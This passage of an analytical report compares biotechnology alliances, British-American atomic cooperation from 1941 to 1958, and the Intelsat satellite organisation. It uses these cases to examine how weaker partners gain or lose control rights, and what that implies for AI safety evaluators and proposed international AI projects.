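A small company's finances may reflect how good its scientists and managers are, so comparing rich and poor companies can't isolate the effect of money. Changes in the stock market are a better test, because investors buy biotechnology shares eagerly in some years and hardly at all in others, for reasons that have little to do with any one company.

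*Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) studied 200 biotechnology alliances from 1980 to 1995. When share sales raised little money, small companies seemed to rely more on alliances to fund their research, and they were more likely to give the larger partner most of the control. Alliances from these periods were significantly less successful than others, and the partners were disproportionately likely to renegotiate them if the market later recovered.

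*Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner and Tsai, 2000), an earlier version of the study, finds that the alliances that did badly were signed when outside money was scarce and gave the larger company most of the control. If drug companies had taken control because they would use it better, these alliances should have done at least as well as the rest.

This is the best evidence for Aghion and Tirole's claim that a partner without cash may cede control even when that makes the project worth less. Nash's rule doesn't predict the poor results, because partners who can pay each other should choose the most valuable division of control even in bad years. The renegotiations alone wouldn't establish the claim, since a small company should also get better terms under Nash's rule once it can raise money elsewhere.

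Weak projects could also explain the results. In a bad year, the most desperate companies may have signed away the most control and also had the least promising drugs. Lerner and Malmendier cite research by Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira that found no support for the idea that biotechnology companies license out only their worse drugs. That finding weakens this explanation but doesn't rule out a decline in quality during bad years. The renegotiations are harder to explain this way, since a drug company would have little reason to offer better terms on a failing project.

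When money is scarce, small biotechnology companies may lose the most important rights without much change in the total number the funder gets. This would explain why the two studies of 200 alliances seem to disagree. Lerner and Merges found no clear link between stock market conditions and the funder's total number of rights. The other study found that funders got fewer of the five rights most important to running an alliance, such as managing trials and manufacturing the drug, when biotechnology companies had recently raised more money. The studies cover the same years, share an author and probably use many of the same contracts, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

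Small companies still face this pressure. *Early Stage Life Sciences Partnerships Raise Later Stage Considerations* (2025), a note from the law firm Sidley, presents long-term partnerships with large companies as a way for young biotechnology companies to survive when funding is uncertain.

### When the funder's control helps

Funders also have good reasons to want control. Executives told Lerner and Malmendier that funders worried researchers would spend the funding on other projects or on work of purely academic interest. The funder can forbid this if the contract names a specific drug candidate and the experiments to run on it. Otherwise it may ask for the right to end the alliance without giving a reason and take broad rights to the research.

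Suppose a drug is worth 100 to the funder if the researchers concentrate on it and 20 if they don't. Side discoveries are worth 20 to the researchers if they concentrate on the drug and 60 if they pursue their own interests. The same discoveries are worth only 30 percent as much to the funder. If the alliance ended early, the drug would lose 5 percent of its value and the funder would have to pay the researchers a fee of 3.

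| | Researchers concentrate on the drug | Researchers pursue side projects |
|---|---|---|
| Funder gains rights to side discoveries | 6 | 18 |
| Funder loses part of the drug's value | 5 | 1 |
| Funder pays the fee | 3 | 3 |
| Funder's net result from ending the alliance | −2 | 14 |

The funder would end the alliance only if the researchers pursued side projects. The researchers would then get the fee of 3 instead of discoveries worth 20, so they concentrate on the drug. The fee protects them because, without it, the funder would gain 1 by ending the alliance even when they had concentrated on the drug.

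Lerner and Malmendier tested this reasoning on 580 research agreements. Termination rights of this kind were more common when the partners couldn't name a specific drug candidate. The link was stronger among research companies with the tightest finances and statistically insignificant among those with plenty of cash, although the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. A funder may therefore demand strong rights from a poor partner partly to make the project work. This argument is weaker for AI safety tests, where the "side project" could be an investigation into a danger the developer would prefer to ignore.

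Counting rights can also exaggerate what a company has lost. *Explaining Preferences for Control Rights in Strategic Alliances* (Haeussler and Higgins, 2012) reports that biotechnology companies surveyed in several countries preferred rights that matched their skills. Companies that planned to start selling drugs themselves also wanted rights over marketing. A small company might do better to leave patent lawsuits to a partner with more lawyers. By this reasoning, when Repligen left marketing to Lilly, it gave up little that it could have used well.

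Haeussler and Higgins also object that earlier researchers treated every right as equally valuable and independent of the others. Lerner and Merges had checked for overlap and found that only 10 of the 300 possible pairs of rights regularly appeared together. But their count still gives a board seat the same weight as the power to shelve a drug.

A small company may also accept a poor deal to improve its reputation. *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality* (Nicholson, Danzon and McCullough, 2002) found that biotechnology companies accepted a discount on their first deal, even though jointly developed drugs were more likely to advance in clinical trials than drugs from a single company. Venture capitalists and stock market investors then valued the small companies substantially more highly. This discount concerned price, not control, but an AI evaluator could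 similarly accept restrictive terms from a famous developer to attract other clients.

### Comparing drug alliances with AI safety ventures

OpenAI's early relationship with Microsoft is the closest AI parallel, because a small research organisation had the knowledge and a large company had the capital. OpenAI also won better commercial terms once other investors and cloud companies wanted to work with it, much as biotechnology companies renegotiated when the stock market recovered.

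A public testing institute is in a weaker position than a biotechnology company in one important respect, because an AI developer already has a model it can sell without the institute. A drug company needs its partner's discovery to have anything to sell. But a shortage of cash is less dangerous for the institute because taxpayers fund it. The biotechnology evidence applies better to private evaluators that depend on a few developers for their income.

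Drug partners can also protect and trade their control rights in ways that many safety ventures can't. A successful drug earns revenue, so Repligen could accept a lower royalty in return for manufacturing rights, but a safety finding usually has no buyer. A patent can stop a drug company from using a discovery without permission, whereas a developer may be able to copy an evaluator's method after seeing it once. Biotechnology companies can go to court over a broken contract, but voluntary testing agreements often contain few duties that a court could enforce.

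These differences suggest that weak partners in safety ventures could lose more control than small biotechnology companies do. Governments are the main exception, because they can legislate. It would be harder to tell whether the loss of control made the safety work worse. Drug research can be judged by whether the drug reaches patients, but safety reviews have no comparable measure, because a model that causes no disaster may have been harmless all along.

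## British–American atomic cooperation, 1941–1958

Britain and the United States built the first atomic bombs together, with the Americans supplying nearly all the money and factories. Although this was a weapons project, it is a useful comparison for joint AI safety projects because the poorer partner held a written veto. Under a 1943 agreement, neither country could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, but Britain gave up that right less than five years later.

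### Britain's early lead

In early 1940, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Other scientists had assumed it would take tons. A British scientific committee called MAUD reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in as little as two years, though perhaps not with Britain's resources alone.

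The American effort was behind the British one, and the official in charge of it had locked the British reports in a safe. In August 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. In October Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the British findings to President Roosevelt. Two days later Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill, proposing that the two countries coordinate the work or even conduct it jointly.

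Churchill didn't reply until December, and then gave only a general assurance that he was willing to collaborate. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep the work secret, although Soviet spies had already penetrated the British project. They also feared that the United States might withdraw from world affairs after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone.

In 1941 Britain was ahead in atomic science, while the United States had greater industrial capacity. Britain could continue its research alone, but its own MAUD Committee thought the full-scale plants would have to be in America. The United States could pay for those plants but still had much to learn from British scientists. A merger then would have let Britain bargain while its knowledge was scarce. It might not have secured lasting rights, because the Americans would have needed Britain less once they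 had learned what the British knew.

### The Americans pull ahead

The American atomic programme grew quickly after the United States entered the war in December 1941, and its progress astonished British scientists who visited in 1942. That July Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should merge its project with the American one while it still had something to offer. He was describing the problem in Powell's model, in which a partner whose contribution is losing value can't rely on promises about the future.

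By then, Bush and his colleague James Conant had decided they no longer needed British help, and in October they persuaded Roosevelt that the United States should build the bomb independently. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the Americans were doing 90 percent of the work and should share as little as they could. In December Roosevelt limited the exchange to information that Britain could use during the war. The Americans stopped sharing what they knew about plutonium and bomb design, among other subjects, which held back a British–Canadian laboratory in Montreal. Britain retaliated by no longer sending scientists to America, which slowed some American work. The Americans responded by ending the exchange altogether.

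British officials then estimated the cost of going on alone. A uranium plant might cost £53 million, including research, and a plutonium reactor in Canada with its supplies another £16.5 million. The work would take 20,000 people and half a million tons of steel from other wartime projects, and probably wouldn't produce a bomb in time to affect the war in Europe. The officials unanimously advised trying again to cooperate first.

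The United States could finish the bomb without Britain, but British help would still be useful. By March 1943 Bush and Conant wanted the physicist James Chadwick and one or two of his colleagues to help design the bomb. The company building the American uranium plant also wanted British comments on its plans.

### The Quebec Agreement

Churchill appealed directly to Roosevelt, and in May 1943 they agreed that the project should be joint. Roosevelt neglected to tell Bush. In July Churchill met Stimson and Bush in London and disclaimed any interest in the commercial uses of atomic energy, because American officials suspected Britain of wanting to build a post-war industry on their discoveries. Nobody at the meeting knew that Roosevelt had ordered a full exchange of information two days earlier, so Churchill may have made an unnecessary concession. Stimson had his own reason to be conciliatory,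 because he had just been arguing with the British about the invasion of France and didn't want to disagree with them about everything.

Anderson drafted an agreement, and Roosevelt and Churchill signed it in Quebec on 19 August. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) contains five main undertakings:

- The two countries would never use the bomb against each other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
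- Neither would give information about it to anyone else without the other's consent.
- The American president would set the terms on which Britain could benefit commercially after the war.
- A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement.

The committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian. Canada hadn't signed the agreement, but Churchill suggested giving it a seat and Roosevelt accepted, according to a letter catalogued by the Churchill Archives Centre (1943). The agreement includes no voting rule. If each country's members had voted together and decisions had needed four of the six votes, the United States could have blocked any proposal and passed one with the support of either partner. By Banzhaf's measure, it would have had 60 percent of the voting power, and Britain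 and Canada 20 percent each. The veto over using the bomb would have been unaffected because it belonged to the American and British governments, not the committee.

The Quebec Agreement promised a full exchange of research but left information about large plants to case-by-case arrangements. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, used this vagueness to restrict what British scientists could see. The committee meant to oversee the exchange met only eight times in two years.

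The United States had more success in holding Britain to the agreement. In 1944 the Americans learned that Britain had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France in return for the use of French patents. They and the Canadians objected that this broke the third undertaking, and Britain broke its promise to France. By then Britain had given up on building its own bomb during the war and had sent many of its best scientists to America, where four of them led groups at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Withdrawing them would have deprived the United States of some valuable staff, but Britain would have lost its access to the project.

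### Consent to the bombing of Japan

At the end of April 1945, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need Britain's views on using the bomb. Churchill approved its use against Japan on 1 July. Three days later Wilson informed the committee, which only noted that the two governments had agreed, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). Britain's consent set no limit on the number of bombs and named no targets.

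The Americans therefore respected the agreement on the occasion that mattered most. But Britain had not tried to refuse, so it's hard to know whether its consent gave it any real control. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes a long-standing view, associated with the official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, that Britain was too weak to do anything except approve what the Americans wanted, and hoped that cooperating would persuade them to continue the partnership after the war. Other historians think Churchill wanted the bomb as a source of power over the Soviet Union. *What's the context* (2015), a British government history post, concludes that Britain did not intend to oppose the decision, which is consistent with both explanations.

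Hymans objects that both groups of historians treat Britain as having a single opinion. Churchill kept the project secret from most of his Cabinet and from the chiefs of staff. When Anderson pleaded for more people to be told, Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister less than two weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, had known nothing about the weapon.

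Even within Churchill's small circle, several people had reservations. Anderson was deeply concerned about using the bomb, and Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, acted on his own initiative in asking Stimson about giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, was also worried but thought Britain couldn't intervene in the American debate. In practice, Britain's veto was Churchill's, and he did not want to use it. A more open British government might at least have made its consent conditional on a warning, though the Americans could have refused the condition and gone ahead.

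### The end of sharing

The Quebec Agreement covered wartime work on the bomb but included little about the postwar period. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, promising that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and his officials couldn't find their copy. Someone had apparently filed it with naval papers without realising that "Tube Alloys" was the code name for atomic work. The British sent Stimson a photocopy in July 1945, but Groves still doubted that the note was genuine.

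In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Attlee and Mackenzie King, declared that they wanted "full and effective cooperation". Their officials also worked on a replacement for the Quebec Agreement that would have required each country only to consult the other, not to get its consent, before using the bomb. Britain was therefore prepared to give up its veto more than two years before it did so, in the hope of getting something it wanted more.

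Britain wanted help with its own reactors. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, explains how the talks failed. American officials didn't want to help build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also pointed out that the United Nations Charter might oblige them to register, and so reveal, any new agreement. When Attlee complained, Truman replied in April 1946 that he had never understood the November declaration to cover the design and operation of plants. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime programme to work on the American one, and that the Americans were keen to cooperate only over uranium ore, where they benefited.

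On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. It created a class of secret information called restricted data and barred American officials from sharing it even with allies. Congress did not know about the Hyde Park promise when it passed the Act, but it knew that Canadian investigators had uncovered a Soviet spy ring that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in Montreal. Once the Act took effect, British scientists still in America could no longer read papers they had written themselves.

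The United States could now make atomic bombs alone, but Britain could not. In January 1947 Attlee's government secretly decided to build its own bomb. British scientists had learned a great deal from the wartime project, but they had gaps in their knowledge, especially about how to work with plutonium metal.

### Uranium and the surrender of the veto

The Americans still needed Britain for uranium. In 1944 the two countries had set up a joint agency to buy ore around the world, and according to the historian Andrew Brown, they hoped to corner the supply. All the ore from the Belgian Congo went to the United States during the war, but from July 1946 the partners split new supplies equally. Britain didn't yet have reactors to use its share, and by late 1947 it had stockpiled about 3,250 tons while the American programme was running short.

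In May 1947 a congressional committee on atomic energy first learned of the Quebec Agreement and was furious that another country had a veto over American weapons. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting that November between the defence secretary, the senior State Department official Robert Lovett, and Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper. Lovett said his department wanted to scrap the veto and move most of Britain's uranium to North America. Vandenberg was satisfied, but said that if this failed he would have to propose conditions on American aid to Britain. Britain was in a financial crisis, and Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan of aid for European recovery.

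The US State Department didn't want to trade aid for uranium. Its *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) report Lovett's view that no British government would sell such an important asset for a sum that would barely ease its financial problems. But the Americans didn't need to threaten Britain explicitly. In a telegram that December, Lovett (1947) asked for someone to tell the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, that the talks had become urgent because some members of Congress were linking uranium to the aid bill.

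The talks produced an informal arrangement, called the modus vivendi, on 7 January 1948. It gave the Americans almost everything they had wanted:

| American aim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| End the wartime agreements, including the British veto | The new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement |
| Get more ore from the Congo | The United States would receive all production for two years |
| Reduce the British stockpile | Britain would keep only what its programme needed and release the rest for American use |
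| Increase the total supply of uranium | The two countries continued to look for new sources together |

Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told Congress that the British arrived with instructions not to ship a single pound of their ore stockpile, but changed their minds when the Americans explained that a shortage would weaken Western security. He had every reason to present the deal as a triumph, but its terms support his account. In return, Britain kept its place on the Combined Policy Committee and received information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed. "We stand to learn more than we give," Lovett said. Arneson later confirmed that the United States consistently got most of the ore and shared less information than Britain would have liked.

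By the definition used for the other cases, Britain lost control because it gave up its veto in a renegotiation. It had some bargaining power, since the Americans badly wanted its uranium, but it needed their aid and information even more. The veto was also of little use in bargaining, because Britain could not enforce it if an American president decided to ignore it, and by 1948 the American government was determined to get rid of it.

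### Shifting power or bad luck?

Changes in relative power explain most of the changes in how much information the two countries exchanged. The Americans cut back the exchange in 1942, when no law prevented sharing and the Quebec Agreement didn't yet exist. They resumed it when they wanted particular British scientists, and became reluctant again once they had a working bomb. Truman refused to help with British reactors more than three months before he signed the McMahon Act, so the Act can't have caused that refusal. The Act did make the refusal much harder to reverse, because even a sympathetic president would then have needed to persuade Congress.

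The missing Hyde Park note probably mattered less than it might seem, because Truman's officials had a copy in 1945 and still interpreted American obligations to Britain narrowly. If Congress had also seen it, the McMahon Act might have included an exception for wartime allies, although the Canadian spy case would have made this unpopular.

Power alone explains the history of Britain's veto less well. Britain obtained the veto in 1943, after it had lost its scientific lead, and kept it for more than two years after the Americans had built the bomb. It obtained the veto partly because Roosevelt was personally committed to Churchill, and kept it partly because few Americans knew about it. The congressional committee did not learn the details of the Quebec Agreement for almost four years, although Soviet intelligence had them within weeks. Senators wanted to abolish the veto when they heard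 about it, so telling them sooner would probably have ended it sooner.

Secrecy helped Britain get a right it might never have got openly, but it also left Roosevelt's successor and Congress feeling little obligation to honour that right. A private promise between leaders about a shared AI project would have the same weakness.

### Britain's own bomb and the 1958 agreement

Attempts to restore full cooperation made little progress, and in 1950 the British physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. In October 1952 Britain tested an atomic bomb off the coast of Australia and became the third nuclear power. British leaders hoped the test would persuade the United States to resume full cooperation. But a month later the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which left Britain several years behind again.

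Britain decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb too, and its first successful test followed in November 1957. The next year Congress amended the McMahon Act, and on 3 July 1958 the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, called "the Great Prize". The agreement let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information on a scale that the United States has allowed no other ally.

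Britain, the weaker partner, seems to have got better terms partly by improving its fallback. It could now make its own weapons, so an American refusal to help would no longer prevent it from having them, and its scientists had results worth exchanging. But the Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in October 1957 probably did much to determine the timing, because it suddenly gave the Americans more reason to want help from their allies. Later that month, two weeks before Britain's successful test, President Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law.

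The 1958 agreement didn't restore Britain's veto over American use of the bomb, but it has lasted far longer than the Quebec Agreement and is still in force. Congress had approved the change in the law that made the agreement possible, so no future president or senator could claim to have been unaware of it.

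## Intelsat, 1964–2001

The United States gave away control in satellite communications, whereas it had taken control back from Britain, the weaker partner, in their atomic partnership. In 1964 the United States and a group of allies founded the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, to own the satellites that would carry telephone calls and television between continents. The United States began with 61 percent of the votes, and an American company managed the system. From 1973 no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the American company had to give up management by 1979.

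### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States could have built the system alone. According to the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), no other country had developed and launched a communications satellite. European countries were several years from launching one on their own rockets, and many years from a system that could compete. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), which Congress authorised to build the network, raised $200 million by selling shares, and investors wanted to buy more than it offered.

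The United States shared Intelsat mostly for political reasons, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by Forethought, a research organisation that thinks a shared AI project could copy Intelsat. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network. The Americans were already ahead in communications satellites, and a network that reached poor countries could draw them away from the Soviet Union, but imposing it on other countries would have undermined that goal.

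The government also wanted to stop AT&T from building a satellite system first. AT&T carried almost all international calls from the United States, and in 1960 it told regulators that it planned its own. It favoured medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to follow them. Most telephone traffic ran between America and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve anyone else. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one spot on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

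Rein and Frank's *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* traces that commitment to an offer Kennedy made in 1961, which Congress wrote into law the following year. Comsat was a private company, but the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of its shares and the public owned the rest.

The partners had little technology to offer, but they agreed to pay 39 percent of the initial cost, or $78 million. They also controlled things that money couldn't easily buy. A global network needed ground stations in other countries, whose governments had to build them or let someone else do it. It also needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated, with each country having one vote. And half of every international call belonged to a foreign telephone authority, so American officials thought European participation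 was desirable if the system was to cover its costs.

### How the partners bargained

The Americans first limited the number of countries in the negotiations. They kept out the United Nations and developing countries because they feared Soviet delays and a demand for equal votes. They insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to Europe.

Comsat preferred to negotiate with one country at a time. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported in March 1964 that this might be impossible, because the idea irritated the Europeans and they had a strong political stake in acting together. The Europeans replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common", and the Americans agreed to meet them as a group that April.

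The Europeans also disliked a plan for Comsat's commercial satellites to serve the American armed forces. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a system if half of it was reserved for the American military. Militaries later set up separate satellite systems. European objections may have contributed to this, but there were also doubts that one system could technically serve both commercial and military users.

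European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but decided that their technology wasn't good enough, so they had a poor fallback in Nash's sense. However, the Americans were in a hurry. They wanted a quick success in the space race, and new transatlantic cables due by 1966 could have taken much of the satellites' business. In Rubinstein's model, impatience weakens a bargainer's position, which helps explain why the Europeans won any concessions.

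The Europeans mainly got a promise about the future. In its position paper, the State Department observed that American bargaining power might be "at its peak" in the system's early years. It predicted that Europeans would ask for assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the temporary one. The two sides made roughly this trade.

### The 1964 terms

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (HMSO, 1966), the British government's edition of the treaty, lists 19 founding countries. Each country's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes.

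| Member | Quota (percent) | Share of the estimated $200 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | $122 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1 | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1 | $12.2 million |
| Canada | 3.75 | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75 | $5.5 million |
| Italy | 2.2 | $4.4 million |
| Japan | 2.0 | $4.0 million |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | $4.0 million |
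| Ten others | 5.7 | $11.4 million |

New members could together take up to 17 percent, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion. The American share, which started at 61 percent, could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 percent (83 percent of 61). Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 percent and the minimum as 50.5. The treaty's figures are more reliable, since an American share that started at 60.1 percent could have fallen just below half.

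A committee made up of the larger members and groups of smaller ones governed Intelsat. It decided ordinary matters by simple majority, and the United States had enough votes to win alone if enough other members attended to make a quorum. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, launches, charges to users and contracts worth more than $500,000, needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. The United States could therefore block any of these decisions but needed support from other members to pass them.

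Britain and France together could supply the extra votes the Americans needed, while France and West Germany, with 12.2 percent, fell just short. The European members held 30.5 percent in total. If they all refused, the Americans could turn only to Canada, Australia and Japan, whose combined 8.5 percent wasn't enough. But for the main decisions needed to build the first global system, the extra share required fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, which those three countries could supply. A united Europe could therefore delay those decisions for two months but not stop them.

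Europe could block the other important decisions only while Intelsat stayed small. Once newcomers held about 4.4 percent of the votes, they could have joined Canada, Australia and Japan to give the Americans the 12.5 points they needed. This assumes that all the newcomers had representatives on the committee, but many small countries did not.

Comsat represented the United States on the committee and managed the system. It recommended which satellites to build, prepared the budgets, chose most contractors and signed the contracts. The committee could reject its major proposals, but Comsat held most of the committee's votes and knew more about the system than anyone else. A useful check was that other members had to approve Comsat's fee as manager.

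The partners received satellite service and a return on their investment. They could also use inventions from Intelsat contracts for free, but only for work on Intelsat's system. They hoped for manufacturing work as well. When bids were comparable in quality, price and timing, Comsat was supposed to spread contracts among members roughly in proportion to their quotas, but Intelsat spent 92 percent of its money in the United States. American companies such as Boeing, Hughes and TRW already had the expertise, test laboratories and clean rooms that satellites required (Pelton 2025), so few foreign bids would have been comparable.

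Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The members may have agreed, or the smaller ones may have seen little point in voting against a partner with a majority. An American negotiator later told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" in those years.

### Why the Americans gave up their majority

The interim agreement required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months. Any permanent agreement had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all the parties a chance to help set general policy.

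This clause gave the weaker members a date and a set of principles to appeal to, but it didn't force the Americans to accept worse terms. The interim agreement would remain in force until a new one replaced it, so if the talks had failed, the United States would have kept its majority and Comsat would have continued to manage the system.

The talks lasted more than two years. Conferences in 1969 and early 1970 failed to produce a text. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that made agreement possible. Forethought dates the compromise to the conference of February and March 1970, while the American negotiator's account dates it to May. A third conference agreed on the text in May 1971. Changing any part still in dispute required a two-thirds majority, so the United States could not rely on its weighted votes alone.

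The threat of rival systems was probably the strongest reason to settle. The United States wanted a single global network, and European countries could weaken it by putting their traffic on their own satellites. American officials had worried about this since at least 1965, when the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* set out a policy on helping other countries develop communications satellites. A 1968 White House memo, the Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference*, discussed France's wish for regional systems, the Franco-German satellite Symphonie, and the planned Soviet network Intersputnik.

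The United States still had one strong source of leverage over Europe, which needed American rockets to launch its satellites. The 1968 memo discussed using launch policy this way. But refusing launches would have given Europeans more reason to build their own rockets, and the United States eventually promised to provide launches for peaceful purposes consistent with agreements such as Intelsat's, according to records published by the US State Department. The promise would apply even if the United States had voted against a proposed satellite, as long as Intelsat made no negative finding about the satellite.

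The Americans also had less to lose by then. They had wanted early control mainly to choose the type of satellite and get the network running quickly. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. By the time of the negotiations, the geostationary design was in place and would have been expensive to reverse.

Forethought concludes that the United States knowingly traded long-term influence for speed and early control. Another view is that the United States expected to keep its technological monopoly and have Comsat run the system indefinitely. The State Department's 1964 paper supports Forethought's conclusion, at least for the diplomats, who expected their bargaining power to decline. Comsat's managers and shareholders may have been more optimistic.

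Intelsat reversed the commitment problem in Britain's atomic partnership. The country making the promise expected its advantage to shrink, so its partners had better reason than Britain had to think they could make it keep its word.

### The permanent agreement

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) took effect in February 1973. It gave the day-to-day running of Intelsat to a board of about 20 governors, who represented the largest investors and groups of smaller ones.

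| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of a member's share | Fixed quota, reduced as others joined | Its share of all use of the satellites |
| American votes | 61 percent, and never below 50.6 | No more than 40 percent |
| Passing an important decision | American votes plus 12.5 points | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors |
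| Blocking an important decision | The United States could do it alone | The United States needed three other governors |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |

A member's share of the costs now depended on its use of the system, so the American share would shrink if other countries' traffic grew faster. Votes were based on a slightly narrower measure of use that left out most domestic traffic. If the United States had 52 percent by this measure and there were 20 governors, it would cast 40 percent of the votes. The other 12 points would be divided equally among the remaining 19 governors, giving each an extra 0.63 points. The smallest investors would gain the most relative to the votes they already had.

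The United States lost much more voting power than the drop in its share of the votes from 61 to 40 percent suggests. Before 1973 it could pass ordinary decisions alone and block any decision, but under the new rules it could do neither. To pass an important decision, it needed at least three other governors with a further 26.7 percent of the votes between them.

Poorer countries gained most from the new Assembly of Parties, in which each government had one vote. The Assembly confirmed the choice of director general, approved the structure of the permanent management and gave its opinion on rival international systems. The telephone authorities and companies that invested in Intelsat had a separate meeting, in which each also had one vote. Under the treaty, only the board had weighted votes, although Forethought describes voting in the investors' meeting as weighted by use.

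Comsat lost its management role gradually. At first, Intelsat had a secretary general who could watch Comsat negotiate major contracts but could not take part or supervise Comsat. A director general had to replace the secretary general by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat until its contract ended in February 1979. The partners waited almost 15 years from the first agreement to take full charge of a system they had helped pay for from the start.

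The United States lost control by the definition used for the other cases, because it gave up its majority and its veto in a renegotiation. It gained a lot in exchange, though most of the gains came before the renegotiation, when it chose the technology and ran the network.

### What the Americans kept

The headquarters stayed in Washington, and the United States could still have the largest vote on the board. The new contract rules also suited American companies, which had far more experience of building satellites. Intelsat had to hold open international tenders and choose the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If several bids were equally good, it would choose among them to encourage worldwide competition, and it no longer had to consider each country's quota. European manufacturers had a fair chance to compete but no guaranteed share of the work.

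The director general also had to contract out as much technical and operational work as was practical. Comsat might win some of this work but was no longer entitled to it.

Either side could leave on three months' notice, as long as it paid its share of existing commitments. A small country that left would lose its votes and its return on investment, but it might still be able to buy service, because the permanent agreement let the board set terms for nonmember users. The United States could have built another network more easily than anyone else, but it would have had to persuade other governments to connect to it after leaving the one they jointly owned.

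### Rival systems and privatisation

The interim arrangements had ruled out regional systems, and the United States wanted the permanent agreement to do the same. That agreement still referred to a single global system, but it allowed members to build others after consulting Intelsat. For international services, the Assembly would consider whether a new system might cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". It could only make a recommendation, so a member could go ahead anyway.

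Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, followed by regional ones such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s. Cowhey and Aronson, in *The Great Satellite Shootout*, describe how a group of would-be competitors in the United States also attacked Intelsat and Comsat from March 1983. The group was led by Orion, a small company with no satellites and no known customers. By 1985, American regulators were deciding whether to let private companies compete with Intelsat, which their government had founded and which by then had more than 100 member countries.

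In the 1990s Intelsat lost much of its telephone business to fibre-optic cables. Its general counsel, Wear (1995), acknowledged in *INTELSAT* that the satellite industry had once needed concerted help from governments but that telecommunications no longer needed their support.

Competition also undermined Intelsat's pricing. It had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service, so when rivals forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Forethought attributes the 2001 privatisation largely to this pressure and to the end of the Cold War, which gave the United States less reason to use satellites to court developing countries. Those countries had equal votes in the Assembly but couldn't use them to keep richer members' traffic on Intelsat's network.

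## Proposals for AI projects shared between governments

Public institutes mostly test AI models that companies have already built. Some researchers want governments to go much further and build advanced AI together, and safety is one of their main reasons. A project with no close rival could slow down at a dangerous point without losing its lead. If several governments oversaw it, no single leader could easily misuse it. None of these proposals is government policy.

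### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a small founding group and a large American share, modelled on Intelsat. It defines AGI more strictly than OpenAI does, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. Advocates in the United States would persuade their government to open talks, and a few other democracies would agree on a joint position before the talks began. The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticise.

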